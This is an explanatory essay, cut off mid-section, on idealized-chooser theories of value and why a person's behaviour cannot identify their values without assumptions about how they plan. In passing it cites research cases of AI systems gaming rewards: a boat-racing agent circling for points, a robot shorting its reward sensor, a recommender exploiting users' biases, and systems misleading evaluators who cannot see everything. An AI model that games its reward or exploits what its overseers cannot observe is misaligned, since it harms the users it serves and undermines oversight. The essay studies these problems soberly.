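# Idealized-chooser definitions of value and the rational-planner assumption

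## Values, behaviour and the idealized chooser

Idealized-chooser definitions of value equate what a person values with what that person would choose if fully informed and reasoning well. Philosophers have used such definitions since the nineteenth century to explain how people can be wrong about their own good. Economists use them to judge policies when people's choices contradict one another, and some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed them as the goal for very capable machines. The definitions appeal to all three groups for much the same reason. People are often bad at getting what they want, and anyone who hopes to help them needs a way to distinguish what they want from their mistakes in pursuing it.

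### Joe in the cafeteria

Joe eats lunch in a cafeteria that offers cream cake and fruit. The director puts the cake at the front of the counter on some days and the fruit at the front on others, and Joe takes whichever is at the front. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the cafeteria example to argue for "nudging" people towards better choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) added Joe in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, specifying that he would pay a small premium for the front item, so he isn't picking idly. Joe's choice is context-dependent, meaning that it changes with a feature (here, display order) that seems irrelevant to what the options are worth.

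With two layouts and two things to take in each, there are four ways Joe could behave overall.

| Policy | Cake in front | Fruit in front |
|---|---|---|
| Always cake | cake | cake |
| Always fruit | fruit | fruit |
| Always the front item | cake | fruit |
| Always the back item | fruit | cake |

Each row is a *policy*, a description of what a person does in every situation. Someone who has watched Joe under both layouts knows that his policy is "always the front item" and can predict every lunch he will eat there, but still doesn't know whether he likes cake.

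To ask that question properly takes some vocabulary, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supply. A *reward function* R attaches a number to each thing Joe can do in each situation, stating how much he values it. A *planner* p is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the person's skill, haste, habit and bias. A planner and a reward function form a *compatible pair* when together they produce the policy π that the person actually follows:

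$$p(R) = \pi$$

The *rational planner* always picks the best action according to the reward function. For a one-off choice like lunch, this is the option with the highest reward. When actions have later consequences, the planner maximizes the expected total reward. If cake is worth 1 to Joe and fruit 0, wherever they are placed, the rational planner always picks cake, which is not what Joe does.

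Several pairs of values and planner fit his behaviour. He may plan rationally and assign a value of 1 to getting the front item and 0 to getting the back one. He may value cake more than fruit but have a planner that picks the nearest item regardless. Or he may value fruit more and have that same planner. All of these pairs correctly predict his choice on every day of the year. The problem is general, since Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with any given policy under some planner.

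One way to avoid the question is to define preferences in terms of choice, with no reference to mental states, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists have largely not followed him. Under Samuelson's definition, Joe prefers cake to fruit on days when the cake is in front and fruit to cake on other days. This accurately records his choices but does not help a cafeteria director who wants to know which layout is better for Joe.

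*Value learning* is the attempt to have a machine work out what people value, so that programmers do not have to write it all down. Written goals can produce behaviour that programmers did not intend. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program meant to race a boat in the game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Copying the person's policy would be simpler, but a machine that copied Joe would bring him whatever stood in front. If it had inferred that he valued fruit, it could find him some in a shop that neither of them had visited.

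The inference needs a planner, though, usually a rational one or a noisy version of it, which picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. People systematically depart from both. Suppose the director puts the cake in front on nine days out of ten, and the machine assumes noisy rationality and a reward function that ignores position. The machine records Joe choosing cake nine times as often as fruit, so the best fit makes cake worth more to him than fruit by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. If the director had put the fruit in front that often instead, the same method would have found an equally strong preference for fruit, because it attributes the effect of the director's placement to Joe's tastes.

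### The parts of an idealized chooser

Another approach defines Joe's values by what an idealized version of him would choose, rather than by what he actually chooses. Infante and colleagues call this version SuperReasoner. He has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory containing everything in print, and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise identical to Joe. If SuperReasoner would choose fruit under both layouts, then by this definition Joe values fruit, and he made a mistake whenever he chose cake.

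Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of this move to two intuitions. The first is that a person's good ought to have some tie to that person's own motivations. The second is that motivations people form while misinformed seem to be worse guides than the ones they would have if they knew the facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but who would love it. This person would desire pineapple if they knew what it tasted like.

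An idealized-chooser definition of value has four parts. The first is the actual person, with all their tastes and ignorance. The second is the *idealization*, the set of corrections that turns the actual person into the idealized chooser. The third is the response that counts, which may be a choice, a desire, or advice to the actual self. The fourth is a *read-off rule* for turning that response into values.

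The read-off rule is easy to overlook because it seems unnecessary in the convenient cases. If SuperReasoner takes the fruit under both layouts, fruit is better. But suppose he takes the front item, just as Joe does. The director could conclude that Joe values frontness, that cake and fruit are equally good for him, or that SuperReasoner needed more correcting, and nothing in SuperReasoner's behaviour settles which is right. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) jokes that one could apply the label "volition-extrapolating" to a process that imagines a man called Fred replaced with a potted plant and then decodes the waving of the leaves. That process has an idealization and a read-off rule, but both are terrible.

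The serious versions of the definition differ in every part. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, reaches his by rejecting simpler ones. A man's good can't be whatever he desires, since he may desire champagne that he knows will disagree with him. Nor is it enough that he feels no regret afterwards, because some kinds of conduct change what he desires, and he may spend the rest of his life as a "contented pig" when he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would desire and seek *now* if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course of conduct open to him and could adequately imagine experiencing them.

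In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a chooser who reflects carefully on whole plans of life. In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, as quoted by Murphy (1999), a desire is rational if it would survive or emerge from "cognitive psychotherapy", which means confronting one's desires with the relevant information. Brandt emphasizes repetition and vividness, so a craving that fades whenever the person thinks clearly about the facts counts as irrational.

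Peter Railton's version, from his 1986 article "Moral Realism", counts a different response from the idealized chooser. In the passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) reproduces, Railton gives a person A complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. This idealized person, A+, has instrumental rationality (skill at fitting means to ends) that is "in no way defective". Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position, not what A+ wants for himself.

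The definition asks what people's fully informed selves would advise them to do, rather than what those selves would want for themselves, because idealizing people changes what they need. Joe, who doesn't know what is in the cream cake, has good reason to read the label. A fully informed Joe has no use for labels, so a definition based on the informed Joe's own wants would count label-reading as worthless to the actual Joe. As an adviser, the informed Joe can still recommend it. Norlin (1995), reviewing the philosopher Connie Rosati's attack on such theories, says that a person would then be asking what their fully informed self, their "Ideal Advisor", would have them pursue. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the vantage point this requires as a bird's-eye view that takes in each of the lives a person might lead, together with the point of view they would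 have while leading it.

In *Nudge* (2008), written for policymakers, Thaler and Sunstein call decisions bad when people would not have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They also say that they want to make people better off as judged by those people themselves. Infante and colleagues take the two statements together to mean that a person's welfare consists in satisfying the preferences they would have revealed under those ideal conditions. They call reconstructing such preferences *preference purification*.

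Yudkowsky starts from a case as simple as Joe's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides on A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky calls it, is for B. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and sincerely explains that Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Learning more about Steve would not correct this error. Fred himself would have to change, in a way he hopes to, so the idealization has to include more than better information. The full formula concerns what humankind would wish if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had also grown up farther together. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists knowing everything the AI knows, thinking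 as fast as the AI, perfect self-knowledge, and better self-control or ability to modify oneself. Apart from self-knowledge and self-modification, this is nearly the same list as in *Nudge*.

| Version | Idealization | Response that counts | Read-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Accurate foresight of all consequences, adequately imagined | Present desire and pursuit | What the person would seek on the whole is their good on the whole |
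| Rawls | Relevant facts and careful reflection | Choice of a plan of life | The chosen plan is the person's good |
| Brandt | Repeated exposure of desires to relevant information | Desires that survive or emerge | These desires count as rational |
| Railton | Full knowledge and imagination, faultless instrumental rationality | What the chooser would want the actual self to want | The answer is the actual self's non-moral good |
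| Thaler and Sunstein | Full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability, complete self-control | Choice | The ideal choice gives the true preference, and departures from it are mistakes |
| Yudkowsky | More knowledge, faster thought, growth towards the people we wish we were | Wishes, including wishes about the idealization | Wishes count where many people's cohere |

The actual person is a single individual in every row but the last, where it is everyone.

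### Making something valuable, or finding that it is

Suppose SuperReasoner takes the fruit. His choice might make fruit the better lunch for Joe, or fruit might have been better for Joe anyway, and SuperReasoner was well placed to notice. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) treats this as a variant of the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*, about whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious or whether it is pious because they love it. On the *constitutive* reading of an idealized-chooser definition, ideal choice makes a thing valuable to the person. On the *evidential* reading, ideal choice is only good evidence of a value that doesn't depend on it.

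The wording of a definition can hide whether a person's idealized attitudes make things valuable or only track their value. *On the limits of idealized values* defines a thing as intrinsically valuable, relative to a person, "if and only if, and because" the person would have certain attitudes towards it after idealization. Without "and because", a believer in fully objective value could also accept the definition, on the grounds that anyone with full information would know the objective values along with the other facts. Sobel makes the same distinction when he says that on a subjective account the right sort of desire *grounds* truths about a person's good, and does not merely track them.

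The philosopher David Enoch thinks that defenders of the constitutive reading have no good reason to idealize a person's desires, unless they are openly revising the ordinary idea of value. In an analogy that Sobel reports, someone who wants to know the time has reason to clean their watch and charge its battery, because there is a right time for the watch to match. If the time shown on the watch *made* it that time, whatever it showed would be correct and nobody would need to bother with the battery. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for them, Enoch sees no reason to correct the desires first.

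Sobel answers with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour a person likes best, a careful tester cleans the palate between samples and varies the order of presentation. These precautions make sure that the taster is responding to what each flavour is really like, and the tester can take them without believing that there is a correct favourite independent of liking. Similarly, information belongs in the idealization because a preference formed without it is not really about the option. This seems right for information, and it suggests that the cafeteria director could vary the order too. It is less clear how the argument supports adding self-control or requiring a person's choices to be consistent. Those corrections change what the taster does with an accurate impression, so they need some further defence.

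The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, whose view Infante and colleagues set out at length, defends the evidential reading. He denies that satisfying preferences constitutes well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational, but he still uses them as evidence because people usually have reasonable beliefs about what would benefit them. Where bias or inattention distorts a preference, he recommends purifying it, much as Enoch would service the watch. A designer of AI could likewise treat extrapolated wishes as the best available guide to what is good for people, without taking a position on what makes it good.

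Much depends on whether Joe has values inside him for the evidence to reveal. *On the limits of idealized values* describes an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot inside it. Clippy's behaviour reveals its values but does not constitute them, because anyone could open the slot and read them. If Clippy became cleverer or better informed, the slot would still show whether its values had stayed the same. The essay assumes that people have no such slot, only a jumble of beliefs, habits and sentiments, so the output of the idealization has to constitute their values, as the contents of the slot do for Clippy. Talk of "the" reward function in inverse reinforcement learning fits the robot better than it fits this picture of a person.

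Defining value by an idealized chooser does not require assuming that Joe plans rationally. The definition applies to him even if he always grabs the front item, which is an advantage over the usual method of inferring rewards. But it may still rely on a rational planner. Railton explicitly stipulates faultless instrumental rationality, and the conditions listed in *Nudge* remove most of what could make a person's choices depart from their reward function. Sidgwick wavers on this point. He grants that his definition is intelligible in terms of fact alone, with no "dictate of Reason" in it, but then says that it accords better with common sense to understand a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. It is unclear whether the director separates Joe's wants from his mistakes when she records SuperReasoner's choices as Joe's values, or only makes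 the rational-planner assumption about SuperReasoner instead of Joe.

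## Why behaviour alone fits any reward

The first half of Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 shows that, for any policy and any reward function, there is some planner under which the two fit. The result assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so the remaining uncertainty about Joe's values can't come from a shortage of data.

To prove that every reward function is compatible with a policy π, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The other half of the theorem, that any planner capable of producing π does so from some reward function, is true by definition. Joe's policy therefore rules out some planners, such as one that takes fruit every day whatever the reward function, but it doesn't rule out any reward functions.

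Nobody believes that Joe's planning ignores what he wants, but the theorem only requires that such a planner exist. Anyone who rejects it as absurd is relying on a view about how people plan that doesn't come from the policy.

### Five accounts of one lunch

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that anyone can construct mechanically from a policy. The *indifferent planner*, written p_π, is the one from the proof. It always outputs π, and they pair it with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. The *greedy planner* p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner is R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The remaining pair needs a definition of the negative of a planner:

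$$-p(R) = p(-R)$$

So −p handles every reward function as p would handle its reverse, and the anti-greedy planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest reward. Given the reward function −R_π, it reproduces the policy because the two reversals cancel:

$$-p_g(-R_\pi) = p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$$

Reversing both the planner p and the reward R in any compatible pair (p, R) gives the *sign-flipped pair* (−p, −R), which produces the same behaviour from the opposite values because the two reversals cancel. This is true even of the pair that correctly describes the person.

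Suppose fruit is really worth 1 to Joe and cake is worth 0, but haste adds 1.5 to the appeal of whichever is in front. If the cake is in front, its appeal is 1.5 and the fruit's is 1, and if the fruit is in front, its appeal is 2.5 and the cake's is 0. Joe therefore takes the front item every time, as do four other versions of him.

| Pair | What Joe values | How Joe plans |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | Fruit 1, cake 0 | Adds 1.5 to the front item and takes the higher total |
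| Hasty, sign-flipped | Fruit −1, cake 0 | Reverses his values, adds 1.5 to the front item and takes the higher total |
| Indifferent | Everything 0 | Takes the front item whatever he values |
| Greedy | Front item 1, back item 0 | Takes what he values most |
| Anti-greedy | Front item −1, back item 0 | Takes what he values least |

These Joes need different things from the cafeteria director. The hasty Joe would do better with the fruit in front, and his sign-flipped version with the cake in front. The layout doesn't matter to the indifferent Joe. The greedy Joe already gets what he wants under either layout. The anti-greedy Joe gets the wrong lunch every day, and the director would help him most by handing him the item at the back.

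Seeing how Joe works on the inside wouldn't be enough to determine what he values either. In the essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent H whose whole program is known. H presses button B(0) until an outsider presses button X, and then it presses button B(1). Another press of X switches it back, and so on until H shuts off. H might value pressing B(0), in which case X is something like coercive brain surgery. It might value pressing B(1), in which case X frees it from annoying social obligations. Or it might be fully rational throughout, with X changing which button gives it pleasure. H's program is equally consistent with all three interpretations.

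One commenter on the essay objected that a retractable pen also has a button that changes what it does, yet nobody asks what the pen values. Armstrong answered that many human values, like H, are swayed by considerations that may or may not be relevant. The objection seems fair for H, since nothing in its program requires us to talk about values. It is less useful to the director, who wants to do well by Joe and so has to attribute some values to him.

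The problem with button X also arises in serious cases, because a policy covers every situation, including those in which someone has drugged or manipulated the person. After coercive brain surgery, one compatible planner-reward pair describes a rational person with new values, and another describes a person who still has the old values but whose planner no longer serves them. Armstrong and Mindermann would like to say that an AI *overrides* people's reward function when it puts them in situations where their policy does badly by that function. But this definition only applies once someone has chosen a pair, and if the AI chooses the one with the rational planner, the surgery doesn't count as overriding the person's reward function.

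### What the ignorance can cost

A machine that must act without knowing Joe's values might at least try to hedge. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how well hedging can work. They studied machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Their measure is *regret*, the difference between the true reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. If the signal could be wrong in any way at all, every policy π satisfies

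$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Even the most careful policy has a worst case at least half as bad as that of the most reckless one.

The proof uses another reversal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible world has a mirror world where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed signal stays the same. The machine can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t. Its two regrets therefore add up to the full gap between the best and worst possible totals, so the larger one is at least half that gap. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but the observed signal can't rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

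Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to value learning by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of a rational planner's. Suppose a machine that brings Joe his lunch knows only that one of the two dishes is worth 1 to him and the other 0. If it always brings fruit, its regret could be 1, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is one half whichever dish Joe values, and no policy can guarantee less.

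The bound concerns the worst case and isn't a forecast. Someone who thought a cake-loving Joe a thousand times less likely than a fruit-loving one would expect to lose very little by bringing fruit. The difficulty is where the thousand comes from. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of the policy given a reward function as a sum over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

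Until someone supplies P(p), a view about which planners are likely, the left-hand side is undefined and Bayesian updating can't begin.

More recent work on ambiguous rewards has the same limit. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call all the reward functions that fit the feedback equally well the *feasible set*, and they choose whatever performs best under the worst member of that set. This precaution is sensible when the set is small, but when the planner could be anything, the set contains every reward function, and the bound from Everitt and colleagues limits what the precaution can achieve.

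Choosing the wrong member of the set can also be worse than making no correction. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example with actions a, b and c, where c is best and human evaluators can't tell a from b. A system that maximizes what the evaluators observe picks c. A system that tries to correct for what they can't see may choose a reward function that fits their feedback perfectly but ranks a highest. The ambiguity in this example comes from hidden information rather than an unknown planner, but a value learner that guesses the planner runs the same risk.

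*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates what happens when a system serves people's behaviour instead of their preferences. Each simulated user had five preferences and five irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliff-hangers, and both affected whether the user watched a video to the end. One recommender was given all ten and chose the video the user was most likely to finish. Users finished about 77% of its choices. A second recommender chose the video the user would enjoy most, and users finished about 46% of its choices. Compared with doing something else, users of the second recommender were about 3 units better off per video, while users of the first were 2.4 units worse off. The sizes of these effects depend on the paper's formula for enjoyment. Still, anyone who applied the greedy account to these users, and took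 whatever they watched to be what they valued, would rank the two recommenders the wrong way round.

### Milder ambiguities

Inverse reinforcement learning has ambiguities even when the planner is rational, but they are easier to handle than those introduced by irrational planners. A rational Joe behaves the same if all his values double or if each rises by 5, which is harmless because the order of his preferences stays the same. A reward function of 0 everywhere is a bigger problem because it makes every action equally good, so it fits any policy even under the rational planner. Early methods avoided this by looking for the reward function under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives. Observing too little behaviour also leaves the reward ambiguous, but an observer can resolve this by watching a rational agent in enough different environments.

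The director could similarly work out both the hasty Joe's values and his bias from a few lunches if she knew what kind of planner he had. Suppose she assumes that being in front adds the same amount to either dish, and she offers Joe money to take the back item. With the fruit at the back, he switches once the payment is worth more than 0.5 to him. With the cake at the back, the payment must be worth more than 2.5. Half the difference between these figures is 1, which is how much more he values fruit than cake. Their average is 1.5, which is the effect of haste.

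But she has only seen more behaviour, and Theorem 1 also applies to the longer record. A sign-flipped Joe, who dislikes both fruit and money and reliably pursues what he dislikes, would have switched at the same payments. Her experiment worked because of what she had already assumed about his planner.

Asking Joe what he prefers, instead of watching what he does, still requires assumptions about his planner, because his answers come out of it too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the impossibility of robustly identifying rewards from demonstrations as a difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning, and contrasts that approach with interactive feedback, in which people respond to what a system does. But *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who learns a reward function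 from human feedback has to assume, explicitly or not, some model of how people's rewards produce the preferences they express. Its studies examine whether designers can reduce the mismatch between model and person by influencing how people express preferences, rather than by changing the model.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple hypotheses isn't enough to learn people's values from their behaviour. This is surprising because a preference for simplicity usually helps with problems of this kind. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but scientists can still choose a sensible one by favouring simple curves. The paper measures the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity* K, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

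The argument starts from a few basic operations. One applies a planner to a reward function to get a policy, and others turn a policy into the indifferent planner p_π or the reward function R_π. The rest pair a planner with the zero reward, pair a reward function with the greedy planner, or negate both parts of a planner-reward pair. Each operation is a short piece of code. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop over the available actions that keeps track of the best one so far.

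Now take the simplest pair compatible with Joe's behaviour, whatever it is. A program that outputs this pair can go on to apply the planner to the reward function, which yields Joe's policy, and then use a few more basic operations to turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. So no degenerate pair is much more complex than the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if these chains of operations never add more than c to a pair's complexity. In such a language, every compatible pair (p, R) satisfies

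$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

and the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. This is their Proposition 7. Proposition 8 concerns the sign-flipped pair:

$$|K(-p, -R) - K(p, R)| \leq c$$

Proposition 8 is a stronger objection, because it holds whether the true account of Joe is simple or complicated. Two extra minus signs make a description longer, so a strict preference for simplicity would favour the pair without them. But which pair needs them can depend on the language, since in some languages it may be easier to search for a minimum than a maximum. Even if the flipped pair is 3 bits longer, the usual way of turning lengths into probabilities makes it only eight times less likely. Elsewhere in science, evidence soon outweighs a factor of eight. Here both pairs make identical predictions about everything Joe will ever do, so the odds stay at eight to one however long anyone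 watches him, and an AI that acted on them would accept a one-in-nine chance of having his values backwards.

Critics have objected that this argument proves too much. One could also describe the universe with a degenerate law, under which all of history happens regardless of the initial conditions, and that doesn't seem to trouble physicists. But physicists mostly want predictions, which are the same under either description. A value learner takes R out of the pair and gives it to a better planner than the person's own, so the difference between the pairs matters a great deal. The analogy is closer when physicists ask what *would* have happened under other conditions, because then they also need to separate the laws from the conditions correctly.

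The paper also claims that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about who is being irrational and when, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answers. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim, their Conjecture 9, but don't prove it. A proof would require a formal definition of "reasonable", which would probably solve the whole problem.

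Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that a reasonable pair has to contain a great deal of information about bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information, because the indifferent and greedy Joes never make a mistake and the anti-greedy Joe makes the same mistake at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and participants in a study of choices under risk disagreed about which answer was rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument.

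A reasonable pair is plausibly complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the conjecture requires the pair to be more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. If brains work by feeding something like wants into something like a planning process, the shortest program for Joe's behaviour may compute the reasonable pair and derive the behaviour from it. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since they would have to be constructed from the reasonable one. The paper doesn't rule this out, but it would require all the detail about bias to add almost no length to the shortest program for the policy, which nobody has shown. The conjecture is therefore best treated as open, though Proposition 8 doesn't depend on it.

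### Attempts to rule out the bad pairs

Since complexity depends on the programming language, an opponent could pick a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and also that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. This does little to weaken their argument, because anyone who designed that language would already have to know the right pair. Rohin Shah, in his introduction to a repost of Armstrong's essay, adds a more modest caution that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly extend to every method that machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models, though he finds it suggestive.

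Counting running time as well as length doesn't change much. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. The greedy pair needs to run Joe's policy only once if the planner can read the reward function's source code and detect that it is just a wrapper around that policy. Otherwise, the planner has to run the policy once for each action it checks against R_π. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof along these lines.

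A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed a stricter test, in which the reward function must be simple and the planner must be quick to compute and much better than random at achieving that reward. This eliminates some of the bad pairs. The anti-greedy planner is as bad at its goal as possible, and no planner can beat random under a zero reward. If a planner is good at pursuing R, its sign-flipped version is correspondingly bad at pursuing −R.

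In the cafeteria, however, the hasty Joe fails the test. If each layout is used half the time, he gets his preferred fruit on half of all days, which is no better than tossing a coin. The greedy Joe passes easily, because "front item 1, back item 0" is a very simple reward function and he achieves it perfectly with no effort. Under the proposal, the feature that looked most like a bias therefore counts as Joe's deepest value. A longer record might help if Joe pursues fruit competently in the rest of his life, but the commenter noticed that the test also tends to pick out simple things that people pursue only as a means to something else.

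Replies to the commenter raised a more general worry that people's actions might, through effects nobody yet understands, be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI that assumed people are good at getting what they want would infer that they want that future. Armstrong added that each obvious constraint removes some bad candidate reward functions but leaves a huge number of others, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that someone who kept adding constraints until only the right reward function remained would have written it by hand. Another commenter doubted that it would take so many constraints, and neither of them demonstrated their claim.

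Evidence about an agent's internal reasoning looks more promising, because Theorem 1 is only about behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house and loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, though he has been betting as if he does. She calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but knowing her program could let us tell which one she has. If she wants money, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to seduce Bob, it estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

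This only works if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. Brains don't have named variables, so Joe has no slot marked "values" as the imaginary robot Clippy does. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a function that turns a snapshot of it into beliefs, preferences and biases. One could require, for instance, that anything the function labels a preference should change more slowly than anything it labels a belief. That seems a good condition, but no scan of Joe's brain would show that it is the right one.

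### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call conditions like this *normative assumptions*. They favour some compatible pairs over others, and nobody can learn them from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison makes more sense for the planner than for Joe's wants, which look like ordinary facts about him. Anyone who calls Joe's haste a mistake rather than a taste is taking a view on how he ought to plan.

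Gorman and Armstrong restate the result in terms of entropy H, which measures how uncertain an observer is:

$$H(R, p) > H(\pi)$$

A planner and a reward together determine a policy, but many such pairs determine the same one, so knowing the policy doesn't identify the pair. This follows from Theorem 1 and does not support Conjecture 9. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a machine can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour, and that normative assumptions have to serve as the labels. They give as examples the assumptions that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it, and that moral values matter more than tastes in food or music. Programmers may add such assumptions without noticing when they "correct" an obvious error in the data. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

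According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the formal analysis of reward ambiguity stays largely the same when researchers add prior knowledge about the true reward function or use a learning algorithm that is unlikely to produce certain reward functions. Such additions can narrow the range of candidate reward functions, but researchers still have to justify them.

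People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, even though Theorem 1 applies to them as much as to any machine. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, and hope that a few of these, combined with enough data, would determine the rest. In the same way, one assumption about haste let the director work out Joe's tastes from a few payments. One candidate assumption is that the regret people express is a sign of error. Another is that Joe's values are defined by what SuperReasoner would choose.

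## Where the rational planner enters the definition

Gorman and Armstrong's normative assumptions include instructions for idealizing people, such as "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me". An idealized-chooser definition combines such an instruction with a rule for inferring a person's values from the choices their idealized self would make. Translating the definition into planners and rewards shows where it relies on rationality. The translation uses only Armstrong and Mindermann's definitions and some elementary algebra, though they don't make it themselves.

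The result depends on what is idealized. The idealization may replace the planner in a planner-reward pair, select the situations in which a person's choices count, or turn the person into someone different. Phrases like "fully informed and rational" tend not to distinguish between these.

### Replacing the planner

Perhaps the most natural way to ask what Joe would choose without his mistakes is to keep his values and give him a better planner. Writing p* for the rational planner, the idealization is

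$$(p, R) \longmapsto (p^*, R)$$

and the ideal choices are p*(R). Gorman and Armstrong define irrationality to match, as a planner's deviation from a perfectly rational one. On this approach a mistake is a choice that the rational planner would not have made with the same R, so nobody can say which of Joe's lunches were mistakes before settling what he values.

The five accounts of Joe's lunch all predict that he takes the front item, but correcting his planner has a different effect in each.

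| Account of Joe | What he values | What he takes once corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | Fruit 1, cake 0 | Always fruit |
| Hasty, sign-flipped | Fruit −1, cake 0 | Always cake |
| Greedy | Front item 1, back item 0 | Always the front item |
| Anti-greedy | Front item −1, back item 0 | Always the back item |
| Indifferent | Everything 0 | Any of these |

Joe could follow only four policies in the cafeteria, and each is his ideal under some account. Outside the cafeteria, too, any policy can be a person's ideal under some account. For any policy π′, we can define R to give 1 to what π′ does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Given R, the rational planner follows π′. By Theorem 1, some other planner turns the same R into what the person actually does. Knowing a person's policy therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour as what they would do without their mistakes.

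An objection along these lines has come up in online discussion of Railton's and Yudkowsky's definitions. Constructing an ideal adviser involves giving him perfect instrumental rationality, usually defined as maximizing utility or minimizing regret. Either definition requires a theory of what is valuable, which the ideal adviser was supposed to provide.

A circular condition can still be informative. For example, x appears on both sides of the equation x = x², but only 0 and 1 satisfy it. The condition that R is whatever a rational pursuer of R would pursue is more like x = x, because every reward function satisfies it.

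The objection is less serious for Railton than for a value learner. Railton starts with a person who already has desires, as a matter of psychology. His definition of what is good for the person can refer to those desires without being circular, because what the person desires now is distinct from what is good for him. Railton does need some fact about the person's desires to exist separately from how well he pursues them. A value learner has to find that fact, and it can't do so from behaviour alone.

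### Choosing the situations

Information can enter the definition without any reference to R. A policy covers every situation, and in Armstrong and Mindermann's setup a situation can include the person's whole history. So when Joe faces a cream cake, his situation differs depending on whether he has read a leaflet about its ingredients. Suppose his policy is as follows.

| Joe's history | Cake in front | Fruit in front |
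|---|---|---|
| Has not read the leaflet | cake | fruit |
| Has read the leaflet | fruit | fruit |

Idealizing Joe by informing him then just means looking at the second row, which was already part of his policy. This avoids the circularity because the row is the same under every compatible pair.

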